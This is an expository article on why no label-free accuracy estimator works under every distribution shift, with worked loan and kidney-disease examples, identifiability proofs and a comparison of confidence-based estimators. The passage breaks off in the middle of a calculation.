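# Why no accuracy estimator is best under every shift, and how to detect concept shift without ground-truth labels

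## Monitoring a classifier when the true answers are late or missing

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a bank can use one to predict whether loan applicants will repay or default, and a hospital can use one to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. The correct class for a case is its ground-truth label, and accuracy is the share of predictions that match these labels. Developers measure accuracy before deployment on cases they already have labels for. Accuracy can change after deployment because the people, transactions or images being classified change.

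The obvious way to monitor a classifier is to compare its predictions with what then happened. For a model that forecasts tomorrow's share prices, that takes a day. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, calls this comparison "outcomes analysis" and accepts that a bank's approach to it will depend on the available data. For many classifiers the outcomes do not exist yet, and for some they never will. An accuracy estimator estimates a model's current accuracy without labels for current cases. No estimator is right under every change in the data, because unlabelled cases do not in general determine accuracy. Changes in the relation between inputs and labels are the most troublesome.

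### Why labels are late or never arrive

A lender knows that a three-year loan has been safely repaid only after three years. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the label delay in consumer credit at 12 to 36 months. Lenders often shorten the wait by choosing a narrower label. *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) describes a common one that counts borrowers as defaulting if they fall 90 days behind within 12 months of receiving the money. Even with this label, the newest loans with a complete set of labels are a year old.

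Card fraud comes to light sooner, but still slowly for a model that approves payments in real time. Sethi et al. (2025), in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, give a delay of one to six months for investigations, customer disputes and chargeback periods, and call this a "blind period". Delays in medicine vary widely. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, lists hours to days for a specialist's final reading of a stroke scan, days to weeks for confirming a case of sepsis, and months for the outcomes of patients referred by an eye-screening system. A second cancer, an outcome mentioned in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, also needs a long follow-up.

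The relation the model learned may change before the labels arrive. *Mind the Gap*, which covers Meta's models for predicting nonpayment, treats this as a main difficulty because the labels describe how customers behaved weeks or months earlier.

Other labels never arrive. A lender that turns an applicant away does not find out whether that person would have repaid. If software reports "normal" chest X-rays on its own, radiologists stop reading them, and the usual audit of discrepancies between readers disappears too, as *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out. A hospital can still pay radiologists to label past scans, but *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes that work as laborious. One expert's opinion is also not always enough. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that pathologists already vary considerably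 on some diagnostic tasks, so the "truth" may have to be a consensus of several experts or the result of a further laboratory test. Using the model can also change the labels. In Kopanitsa's example, an early-warning score prompts earlier treatment, which changes the outcome, so a correct alarm may look like a false one.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, put late and missing labels into one expression. For a prediction made at time k, the label is available at time t if

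1[k + Δ ≤ t] · A = 1.

The first factor is 1 once the delay Δ has passed, and the second is 1 if anyone ever supplies the label. If the delay is unrelated to the model or the label, accuracy computed on the available labels is only out of date. If which labels arrive depends on the model's decision, as with rejected applicants, or on the label itself, the accuracy figure is biased. Loan data can have this bias even when the lender rejects nobody, because a default may be known by the fourth month, while most repayments become certain only at the end of the term. The first labels from a batch of loans are therefore mostly defaults.

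### What an accuracy estimator receives and returns

Without labels, engineers commonly use shifts in the inputs and in the model's predictions as stand-ins for performance, a practice that Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) describe in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies. But inputs can shift without any loss of accuracy. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) warn that teams who treat every shift as a loss will retrain models unnecessarily. Accuracy estimators are designed to estimate performance directly.

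Developers train and validate the model on data from a source distribution pₛ(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. In use, the model handles cases from a target distribution pₜ(x, y). An accuracy estimator receives the model, labelled source cases, and unlabelled target inputs sampled from pₜ(x). The model's predictions on those inputs are also available, since they require only running the model. The estimator estimates the probability that a prediction on a target case is correct. Its estimation error is the absolute difference, in percentage points, between this estimate and the true target accuracy.

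A deployed model is usually fixed, so the same input always yields the same output. Kivimäki and colleagues observe that a persistent change in such a model's performance can only come from a change in the data, provided the surrounding software works. A short-lived change can be due to chance, because monitoring often has to work with batches of a few hundred cases. If a model's true accuracy is 87.5%, its accuracy on random batches of 200 cases has a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points even without any shift.

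### Confidence scores and calibration

Besides a class, most classifiers produce a number for each possible class, scaled so that the numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The largest of them serves as the confidence score of the prediction. It is tempting to read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right, and that reading is sound only if the model is calibrated. Kivimäki and colleagues define a model as perfectly calibrated on a distribution if, for every score s,

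P(prediction correct | score = s) = s.

Suppose a lender knows only whether each loan applicant belongs to group A or group B. Group A makes up 70% of applicants and repays 95% of the time; group B makes up 30% and repays 70% of the time. Because repayment is more likely than default in both groups, the model predicts "repays" for everyone, with a score of 0.95 for group A and 0.70 for group B. Of 1,000 applicants, 700 are in group A and 665 of them repay, while 300 are in group B and 210 of them repay. The model is calibrated because each score matches the fraction of correct predictions among the applicants who received it. Its accuracy is 875 out of 1,000, or 87.5%. The lender grants every loan, so the labels in this example are late but never missing.

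The calibration gap is true accuracy minus the mean confidence score on the same data. Here the mean score is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.875, which equals the true accuracy, so the gap is zero. If the model had given group B a score of 0.80, the mean would have been 0.905 and the gap −3 points, meaning the model was overconfident.

Calibration is a weaker requirement than it may seem. A model that gave all 1,000 applicants a score of 0.875 would be calibrated too, but its scores would not help the lender tell safe applicants from risky ones. Calibration also depends on the distribution of applicants, so a model that is calibrated on last year's applicants may not be calibrated on this year's.

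### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y).

The joint probability of an applicant's features x and outcome y can be written as P(x)P(y|x), which corresponds to drawing an applicant and then that applicant's outcome, or as P(y)P(x|y), which corresponds to drawing an outcome and then an applicant with that outcome. The standard types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

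Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs p(x) changes but p(y|x), the chance of each label given the input, stays the same. Suppose an advertising campaign attracts more of group B, so the mix moves from 70/30 to 40/60, while each group still repays at its old rate. Accuracy falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 80% because more applicants now have the lower score, though both scores are still right. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) gives the medical example of a model that infers disease from symptoms, trained on an unrepresentative part of the population and then applied to all of it.

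Under concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input now has different chances of each label. Suppose the mix stays at 70/30, but a large employer of group B closes and the group's repayment rate falls from 70% to 40%. Accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 78.5%. This is pure concept shift because the distribution of inputs has not changed, so monitoring the inputs alone will miss it. The model still gives group B a score of 0.70, when 0.40 would be correct. It also still predicts that group B will repay, although predicting "defaults" for that group would raise overall accuracy to 84.5%.

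Fraud comes close to the pure case in practice. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes attackers who change their methods while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate transactions. Concept shift can also occur when the definition of a label changes, which is how the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in Dive into Deep Learning introduces it. If the lender began to count 60 days of arrears as default instead of 90, borrowers whose conduct had not changed would be more likely to be labeled "default".

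Under label shift the class frequencies p(y) change and p(x|y), the inputs typical of each class, stay the same. An epidemic is the usual illustration: more people have the disease, and the sick show the same symptoms as before. Label shift generally changes p(y|x) too, because by Bayes' rule

pₜ(y|x) is proportional to pₛ(y|x) × pₜ(y) / pₛ(y).

In the loan example, 12.5% of applicants default, and group B accounts for 24% of those who repay and 72% of those who default. If the default rate doubles to 25% while these two percentages stay fixed, group B's repayment rate drops from 70% to 50%, group A's drops from 95% to about 89%, and group B's share of applicants rises to 36%. Because the repayment rates within each group change, this label shift is not also a covariate shift. Both can hold at once when the input determines the label with certainty, because reweighting cannot change a probability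 of 0 or 1.

Class frequencies can change without label shift. In the covariate-shift case above, the overall default rate rises from 12.5% to 20% even though neither group's default rate has risen. Prati and de Faria describe class prevalence changing while P(Y|X) stays the same, which fits that case but not label shift as defined here.

| Situation | Share of A | A repays | Share of B | B repays | Accuracy |
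|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 70% | 95% | 30% | 70% | 87.5% |
| Covariate shift | 40% | 95% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Pure concept shift | 70% | 95% | 30% | 40% | 78.5% |
| Label shift | 64% | 89.1% | 36% | 50% | 75% |
| New mix, and B repays less | 40% | 95% | 60% | 40% | 62% |

The last row combines the new mix with the fall in group B's repayment. The loss of 25.5 points exceeds the sum of the two separate losses (7.5 and 9 points) because the fall now affects twice as many applicants.

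Authors disagree about what to call a change in both p(y|x) and p(x). *Confidence-based Estimators* defines concept shift as a change in p(y|x), but uses the general term "dataset shift" when p(x) changes as well. In their later paper on binary classification, Kivimäki and colleagues define concept shift as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays fixed. In the literature on data streams (data that arrive continuously), *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* by Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) uses "concept drift" for any change in the distribution over time, "real drift" for a change in p(y|x) and "virtual drift" for a change in p(x). *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (2026), however, uses "real drift" only when p(y|x) alone changes, and Hinder and colleagues mention that some authors use "concept shift" for any abrupt change.

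Here, concept shift means any change in p(y|x), whether or not p(x) also changes, and pure concept shift means a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. Most label shift is also concept shift by this definition, but it keeps its own name because the new class frequencies determine every change in p(y|x).

Any of these shifts can be abrupt, gradual or recurring. An abrupt change replaces the old distribution at a single moment, as when a lender adopts a new definition of default. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a gradual change as one in which the old and new distributions coexist for a while and a growing share of cases comes from the new one. A recurring change brings back an earlier distribution, as the seasons do. If it lasts a single winter, it ends before the lender has a full set of twelve-month labels for any of the loans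 it affected.

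## Why unlabelled data do not determine accuracy

An accuracy estimator has only limited samples of labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs, so every estimate has some random error. Larger samples reduce this error, but they cannot remove the error that comes from not knowing how labels depend on inputs in the target. Even a lender that knew the source distribution pₛ(x, y) and the distribution of target inputs pₜ(x) exactly could not calculate a model's accuracy on the target, because accuracy also depends on pₜ(y|x), which those distributions do not determine. The lender has to assume something about how pₜ(y|x) relates to the source.

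A quantity is identifiable if the observable data and the assumptions together allow only one value for it. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) establishes when target accuracy is identifiable.

### The proposition and its proof

Their Proposition 1 applies when a method must estimate accuracy for any classifier it is given. Target accuracy is then identifiable if and only if pₛ(x, y), pₜ(x) and any assumptions about the shift together determine a unique pₜ(y|x).

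One direction is short. If only one pₜ(y|x) is possible, the error of any classifier f follows from known quantities:

error(f) = E over x from pₜ(x) of P(y ≠ f(x) | x).

For the other direction, take two labels, 0 and 1, and suppose that two conditional distributions p(y|x) and p′(y|x) both remain possible. They differ on some set of inputs that has positive probability in the target. Garg and colleagues build a classifier that does as badly as possible under p compared with p′:

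- f(x) = 0 wherever p(1|x) > p′(1|x)
- f(x) = 1 wherever p(1|x) < p′(1|x)

Where p and p′ agree, f can predict anything. On an input where f predicts 0, it errs with probability p(1|x) under p and with the smaller probability p′(1|x) under p′. On an input where f predicts 1, it errs with probability p(0|x) under p, and this again exceeds p′(0|x). Every input on which p and p′ differ adds to the error gap in the same direction, so nothing cancels:

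error under p − error under p′ = E over x from pₜ(x) of |p(1|x) − p′(1|x)| > 0.

The observable data are the same under p and p′, but f's accuracy differs between them, so it is not identifiable from those data. Making accuracy identifiable for every classifier requires ruling out all but one pₜ(y|x).

In the loan example, the lender does not know whether group B's repayment rate is still 70% or has fallen to 40%, but nothing else has changed. With p as the 70% case, the constructed classifier predicts "defaults" for group B. Suppose it predicts "repays" for group A. Its accuracy is then 75.5% if group B's repayment rate is 70% and 84.5% if it is 40%. The 9-point gap is group B's 30% share multiplied by the 30-point difference in its repayment rate.

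Garg and colleagues conclude that identifying accuracy is in general as hard as identifying the best possible classifier. If a method could give any classifier's target accuracy without labels, the lender could apply it to two models that differ only in their prediction for group B. If the model that predicts "repays" is 78.5% accurate and the one that predicts "defaults" is 84.5% accurate, then "defaults" is the better prediction, and the 6-point gap implies that group B repays 40% of the time. Repeating this for every group would reveal all of pₜ(y|x).

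### One set of data, two accuracies

Without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift (Corollary 1). Even covariate shift and label shift, two of the most familiar assumptions, conflict with each other.

Each assumption makes it possible to compute the target error by reweighting source errors. Any average over the target equals an average over the source in which each case has the weight pₜ(x, y)/pₛ(x, y). Under covariate shift p(y|x) is the same in both distributions and cancels, so that

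target error = E over (x, y) from pₛ of [pₜ(x)/pₛ(x)] · 1[f(x) ≠ y].

Under label shift p(x|y) cancels instead, and

target error = E over (x, y) from pₛ of [pₜ(y)/pₛ(y)] · 1[f(x) ≠ y].

The covariate-shift formula requires every input found in the target to also occur in the source. Its weights can be computed directly from the two input distributions. The label-shift weights are harder to obtain because the target class frequencies pₜ(y) are unknown, and *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) treats estimating the corresponding ratio as the hardest step. The inputs determine these weights if no class's input distribution is a mixture of the others'.

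Now let y = 1 mean that a patient has kidney disease and x = 1 that the patient has high blood pressure. In the source, half of the patients have the disease. High blood pressure occurs in 90% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without it, so 60% of all source patients have it. The model predicts disease exactly when blood pressure is high. It is right for 90% of patients with the disease and 70% of those without it, so its source accuracy is 80%. In the target, 78% of patients have high blood pressure.

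Under covariate shift, the weight is 0.78/0.60 = 1.3 for patients with high blood pressure and 0.22/0.40 = 0.55 for the others. Under label shift, the target share q of diseased patients must satisfy 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.78, which gives q = 0.8. The weight is then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for diseased patients and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for healthy ones.

| Type of error | Share of source | Weight, covariate shift | Share of target | Weight, label shift | Share of target |
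|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, no disease | 15% | 1.3 | 19.5% | 0.4 | 6% |
| Normal blood pressure, disease | 5% | 0.55 | 2.75% | 1.6 | 8% |
| All errors | 20% | | 22.25% | | 14% |

Accuracy falls to 77.75% under covariate shift but rises to 86% under label shift, so the unlabelled data do not show even whether the model has become worse or better. Under covariate shift, the model predicts disease more often, and those predictions are right only 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for predictions of health. Under label shift, more of the patients are diseased, and the model classifies diseased patients more accurately than healthy ones. A million more blood-pressure readings would only confirm the figure of 78%, which fits both explanations. Medical knowledge does not show which shift occurred either, because high blood pressure can damage the kidneys and kidney disease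 can raise blood pressure.

Example 1 in the paper by Garg and colleagues has the same structure but a continuous input. In the source, class 0 makes up a fraction α of cases. Inputs are normally distributed within each class, with mean μ₁ for class 0, mean μ₂ for class 1 and the same variance for both. The target inputs follow the same mixture with β in place of α. That could be label shift, with class 0 now making up a fraction β, or covariate shift, with p(y|x) unchanged. Garg and colleagues conclude that every classifier has a different error under the two shifts. This is too strong, because their appendix contains a sign error. The term for missed class-1 cases should have the factor β − α instead of α − β, and with the correct sign the terms can cancel. If α = 1/2 and the classifier's threshold lies halfway between μ₁ and μ₂, the error under either shift is the same as in the source.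 The corollary still holds because it requires only one classifier for which the errors differ.

Existing estimators make different assumptions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have studied performance estimation mainly under strong assumptions about where the shift originates, most commonly that the distribution of inputs changes but p(y|x) does not.

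### What follows for a "best" estimator

One estimator dominates another if its error is no larger under every shift considered and smaller under at least one. In the kidney example, reweighting by input gives 77.75%, which is correct under covariate shift, and reweighting by class gives 86%, which is correct under label shift. Each is wrong by 8.25 points under the other shift. No estimator can dominate both, because it would need zero error under both shifts and would therefore have to return both 77.75% and 86% from the same data.

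Adding randomness does not help. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so a randomised estimator's outputs do too.

If any shift is allowed, domination is nearly useless for ranking estimators. For example, no estimator dominates a monitoring system that ignores all data and always reports 95%. Whatever the inputs look like, some pₜ(y|x) makes the true accuracy exactly 95%, so an estimator that never did worse would also have to report 95% every time. A claim that one estimator is better than another therefore has to refer to a narrower set of shifts. Garg and colleagues found that their estimator, average thresholded confidence, outperformed earlier ones on a range of image and text benchmarks, and they acknowledge that it must fail under some other shifts. These results are consistent with the corollary because any benchmark contains a limited selection of shifts.

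Worst-case error is a more informative criterion. For any estimate a, the distances from a to 77.75% and from a to 86% add to at least 8.25 percentage points, so the larger distance is at least 4.125 points. The midpoint, 81.875%, achieves this minimum. In general, the worst-case error is at least half the distance between the lowest and highest accuracies that remain possible.

If pₜ(y|x) may change arbitrarily, that distance is 100 points, because the predictions could all be right or all be wrong. An estimator that always answers 50% is off by at most 50 points, and no estimator can guarantee a smaller error. Very large accuracy losses are easy to produce in experiments without changing the inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of monitoring for neural networks that classify tabular data, applied pure concept shift to ten datasets. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points on nine of them,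 while the study's label-free detector did almost no better than it had without any shift.

Limiting how much p(y|x) can change gives a more useful bound. Suppose there are two labels, and the probability of label 1 given the input changes by at most e percentage points on average over the target inputs. The true accuracy then lies within e points of the estimate that assumes covariate shift. Both ends of this range are possible if the range stays between 0% and 100%, so the estimate's worst-case error is e points. For e = 10 in the kidney example, accuracy lies between 67.75% and 87.75%.

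The effect on a particular model's accuracy can be much smaller than e. Under label shift in the kidney example, the probability of disease rises from 75% to about 92% for patients with high blood pressure and from 12.5% to about 36% for the others. The average change is 18.75 points, but accuracy differs from the covariate-shift figure by only 8.25 points, because the first increase makes predictions of disease right more often while the second makes predictions of health wrong more often. A model that predicted "healthy" for everyone would show the full difference of 18.75 points, because both increases would make its predictions wrong more often. The proof of Proposition 1 would construct this classifier here.

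A similar term appears in a learning-theory bound on the target error of a classifier trained on source data (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 2*). The bound adds the distance between the source and target input distributions to the average change in the labelling function over source inputs. Unlabelled data help to estimate the distance but not the change in labelling.

The same reasoning applies to methods that return a range instead of a single number. In the kidney example, an interval for accuracy that is valid under both covariate shift and label shift must cover 77.75% to 86%, however many patients the hospital has seen. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for prediction sets, which list several plausible classes for a case when one prediction is too uncertain. Each class should appear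 in the list for a chosen share of the cases that belong to it. The proof uses two target distributions with the same distribution of inputs. In only one of them, a certain class also occurs in a region where the model's scores make it look implausible. A rule without target labels must include the class in that region to be reliable under both distributions, which lengthens the lists needlessly under the distribution where the class never occurs there.

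### Limits of the result

Accuracy estimation can still be possible in some applications, because Proposition 1 allows any shift, while people who run a model often know something about what can change. The formulas above give exact answers under covariate shift and label shift when their conditions hold. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) shows that a joint change in the labels and a few features can also be identifiable, although a general joint change is not. Such assumptions shrink the set of target distributions compatible with the observations, as Han and colleagues say of their own theorem.

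The proposition also concerns arbitrary classifiers. For one given classifier, it is possible to know the accuracy without knowing pₜ(y|x). In the kidney example, if high blood pressure instead occurred in 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones, the model would be right 90% of the time in each class, and each of its two predictions would be right 90% of the time in the source. If the share of patients with high blood pressure then rose from 50% to 74%, accuracy would be 90% under either covariate shift or label shift. But pₜ(y|x) would still differ between the two, since someone with high blood pressure would have a 90% chance of disease under covariate shift and a 97% chance under label shift.

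Calibration on the target also determines accuracy without fully determining pₜ(y|x). Kivimäki and colleagues prove that if a model's scores are calibrated on the target, their mean is an unbiased estimate of the model's target accuracy. For example, if the lender's model gives every applicant a score of 0.875 and that score is calibrated on this year's applicants, 87.5% of them repay and the accuracy is 87.5%. The accuracy is the same whether group A repays 95% of the time and group B 70%, or group A 89% and group B 84%. But calibration on the target is itself an assumption about pₜ(y|x), and the lender cannot check it without labels.

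A best method may exist within a restricted family of shifts. In *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*, Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023) derive the smallest large-sample variance that a well-behaved estimator of target error can have under several shift assumptions, including covariate and label shift. They also construct estimators that attain it. These are best in the sense of being the most precise among estimators that are all correct if the assumption holds. Their setting is easier than the lender's because it includes some labelled target cases. They point out that without any assumption about the shift, source data carry no information about the target, and a viable estimate is the average error on the labelled target cases alone.

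This kind of precision does not protect against a wrong assumption. Qiu and colleagues calculate the bias of their estimator when the assumed relation between source and target does not hold. If some target inputs do not occur in the source, the estimate may move arbitrarily far from the truth as the sample grows.

### An earlier impossibility result about learning

Garg and colleagues cite an older theorem from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010). It concerns algorithms that learn a classifier for the target from labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs, whereas an accuracy estimator assesses a classifier that already exists. An algorithm succeeds if its classifier has nearly the lowest target error of any in a chosen class, such as all rules that predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it.

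Earlier work had shown that learning is possible if the source and target input distributions are similar, as measured using the chosen class of classifiers, and one classifier in that class has low error on both distributions. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the covariate shift assumption cannot replace either condition.

In one of their examples, the source inputs are odd multiples of a small number ξ, all with label 0, and the target inputs are even multiples, all with label 1. No input occurs in both distributions, so the same p(y|x) fits both and the covariate shift assumption holds. The odd and even points are so closely interleaved that threshold rules can hardly tell the two sets apart. Yet the best rule for the source predicts 0 almost everywhere and gets nearly every target case wrong.

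The proof uses two possible labellings of the target data, one in which every point has label 1 and one in which every point has label 0. Both agree with all the source data. Whatever classifier the algorithm produces, its error rates under the two labellings add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them. Likewise, if a fixed model being monitored has 90% accuracy under one labelling, it has 10% under the other.

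This is compatible with the claim that covariate shift makes accuracy identifiable, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Garg and colleagues require every target input to occur in the source and assume that pₛ(x, y) is known exactly, whereas Ben-David and colleagues work with finite samples and distributions that do not overlap. They note that the outcome would not change if the target points missing from the source had a very small probability there. Unlimited source data would then include labels for those points, but a sample of any realistic size would almost never contain them.

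More generous overlap does not always solve the problem either. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the required samples can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives a version in which source and target share the same labels and every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target. The learner even knows a very simple class that contains a perfect classifier for the target. For some such classes, no algorithm can reach error ε with failure probability δ if the source and target samples together contain fewer than

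√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N)

cases, where N is the number of possible inputs. With 60 yes-or-no features and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 960 million cases.

Ben-David and colleagues also show how training on reweighted source data can fail. In one instance of their construction, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The algorithm receives the same data whether the target labels are 1, as in the source, or have changed to 0. If they are 1, a threshold rule trained on the reweighted source approaches zero error, and one trained on the original source is always wrong. If they have changed to 0, the reweighted rule is almost always wrong and the original one is almost always right.

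### Looser statements of the result

Kivimäki and colleagues cite Garg and colleagues for the claim that no estimator can prevail under concept shift and that none is best in all cases. This is a reasonable warning to practitioners, but it differs from the theorem in important ways.

Corollary 1 implies that no estimator is right under every concept shift, but an estimator can still be right under some of them. Label shift, for example, generally changes p(y|x), yet reweighting by class still gives the exact accuracy. Kivimäki and colleagues have only pure concept shift in mind, but exceptions exist there too. If group A's repayment rate falls from 95% to 92% and group B's rises from 70% to 77%, the lender's accuracy and the mean confidence score both remain 87.5%, so the estimate is still correct. Because the inputs have not changed, an estimator that is right without a shift will return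 the source accuracy again, which is correct only when the changes happen to cancel.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) interprets the theorem more carefully, as showing that a model's degradation cannot be predicted "with certainty". It adds that detecting pure concept shift requires new labelled data.

Kivimäki and colleagues say their experiments show empirically that no estimator is best in all cases. Different estimators did perform best for different models. However, the experiments tested only covariate shift, changing the proportions of easy and hard cases while keeping p(y|x) fixed. Accuracy was therefore identifiable throughout, so the corollary cannot explain why the ranking changed. The errors of estimators that average calibrated confidence scores closely followed the calibration error of the model under test.

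## How confidence scores are turned into an accuracy estimate

Confidence-based estimators use a model's confidence scores in place of the missing target labels. Each estimator makes a different assumption about how the scores relate to correctness on the target data, so their estimates can differ widely.

Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of labelled source cases, with a mean score of 0.86. It is overconfident, with a calibration gap of −6 points. On a batch of unlabelled target cases, its mean score falls to 0.79. The share of scores below a threshold set from the source data rises from 20% in the source to 35% in the target. Average Confidence then estimates the target accuracy at 79%, Difference of Confidences at 73% and Average Thresholded Confidence at 65%.

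### Average Confidence

Average Confidence needs only the model's scores on the target cases. The estimate is their mean, here 79%.

To see when this is right, let C = 1 for a correct prediction and C = 0 for a wrong one, and let S be the score. If the model is calibrated on the target, P(C = 1 | S = s) = s for every score s, so

target accuracy = P(C = 1) = E[P(C = 1 | S)] = E[S].

The mean of n randomly drawn scores has expectation E[S], so it is an unbiased estimate of target accuracy. Kivimäki and colleagues also show that the variance of this mean is at most 1/(4n) for independent cases, so it converges to the true accuracy as n grows. For 500 cases, the standard deviation is at most 2.2 percentage points.

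For large batches, the error of Average Confidence is the size of the calibration gap on the target. The method therefore only needs that gap to be zero, not calibration at every score. In the example, the gap measured with source labels is already −6 points. A developer would normally recalibrate the model first, replacing each score with the fraction of correct predictions among source cases with similar scores. This removes the gap on the source, but there may still be one on the target.

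A monitoring team also needs to know how far the accuracy of one batch can stray from the estimate. With calibrated scores, each prediction is like the toss of a coin with its own known bias. If the tosses are independent, the number K of correct predictions follows a Poisson binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = sum over all sets A of k predictions of [product of sᵢ for i in A] × [product of (1 − sⱼ) for j not in A].

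Each term is the probability that the predictions in A are correct and all others wrong. With three predictions scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the chance of exactly two correct ones is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.444.

Adding the terms one by one quickly becomes impossible as the batch grows, since there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 predictions from 100. Kivimäki and colleagues instead use an algorithm based on the fast Fourier transform, which computes the exact distribution almost instantly. Cutting off 2.5% of the distribution at each end leaves a 95% confidence interval for the batch's accuracy.

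Suppose the lender's model scores 200 applicants, of whom 140 are in group A with a score of 0.95 and 60 are in group B with a score of 0.70. The expected number of correct predictions is 175, and the variance is

140 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 19.25.

The standard deviation is therefore about 4.4 applicants, or 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 92%. The interval accounts only for chance in the outcomes, not for miscalibrated scores. It is also too narrow if outcomes depend on each other, as when a recession makes many borrowers default together.

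If the scores are calibrated, their mean is a better estimate of the model's long-run accuracy than the accuracy measured from the same cases' labels. Over random batches of 200 applicants, the lender's mean score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with 2.3 points for measured accuracy. The mean score depends only on how many applicants come from each group, while measured accuracy also depends on which of them happen to default.

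### Difference of Confidences

Guillory and colleagues proposed Difference of Confidences (DoC) in 2021. Its simplest version, which Kivimäki and colleagues call DoC-Feat, subtracts the fall in mean confidence from the source accuracy:

estimate = source accuracy − (mean source score − mean target score).

In the example this is 80 − (86 − 79) = 73%. This equals the mean target score plus the source calibration gap, or 79 + (80 − 86). DoC-Feat therefore assumes that the calibration gap is the same in the target as in the source, so the model can be overconfident as long as it is overconfident by the same amount in both.

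Garg and colleagues print this formula with the source error where the source accuracy should be. In their version, the fall in confidence would lower the estimated error from 20% to 13%.

If the model is calibrated on the source, DoC-Feat and Average Confidence give the same estimate. Average Confidence is wrong by the size of the target gap, and DoC-Feat by the change in the gap from source to target. DoC-Feat is therefore closer whenever the target gap has the same sign as the source gap and is more than half as large. Kivimäki and colleagues say DoC-Feat can be better only if an overconfident model becomes more overconfident, or an underconfident one more underconfident, but this condition is too strict. If the true accuracy in the example were 74%, the model's overconfidence would have shrunk from 6 points to 5, but DoC-Feat would be wrong by only 1 point and Average Confidence by 5.

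The full method of Guillory and colleagues estimates how far accuracy falls for each point of lost confidence, rather than assuming it falls one point. The developer makes several shifted copies of the labelled source data by adding different kinds of synthetic noise, then fits a regression to these copies that predicts accuracy from the fall in confidence. If accuracy on the copies fell by 1.5 points for each point of confidence, the 7-point fall in confidence in the example would give an estimate of 80 − 10.5 = 69.5%. This works only if confidence and accuracy are related in the same way under the real shift as under the synthetic ones.

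Noise that suits images may not suit tabular data. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024) instead made their copies by randomly resampling the labelled data. Confidence and accuracy vary across these copies only by chance. If the model is calibrated on the source, the fitted slope will be close to 1, and the regression will add little to DoC-Feat.

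### Average Thresholded Confidence

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) counts low scores instead of averaging all of them. Garg and colleagues choose a threshold t on labelled source data so that

share of source cases with a score below t = source error rate.

The estimate is then

target accuracy = 1 − share of target cases with a score below t.

In the example, the source error rate is 20%, so t is the value with 20% of source scores below it. In the target, 35% of scores lie below t, so the estimated accuracy is 65%.

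The score can be the usual confidence score or the negative entropy, which is the sum of p log p over the model's class probabilities p and is higher when the probability is concentrated on few classes. ATC depends only on how the score ranks the cases. With two classes, both scores give the same ranking and therefore the same estimate. Even severe overconfidence doesn't affect ATC as long as it preserves the ranking.

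ATC in effect treats every prediction below the threshold t as wrong and every prediction above it as right. Many of these judgements are mistaken, but the mistakes cancel on the source data because Garg and colleagues choose t so that the share of source cases below it matches the source error rate. Suppose the model gets 200 of 1,000 source cases wrong, so that 200 cases fall below t. If 120 of those 200 are in fact wrong, ATC counts the other 80 as errors although they are correct, and it counts the 80 errors above t as correct. The estimate for the target data is right if the two kinds of mistake cancel there too.

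There is no general reason why they should. In this example, the model is wrong on 60% of the cases below the threshold and on 10% of those above it. If both rates stayed the same in the target, 1,000 target cases would contain

350 × 0.60 + 650 × 0.10 = 275

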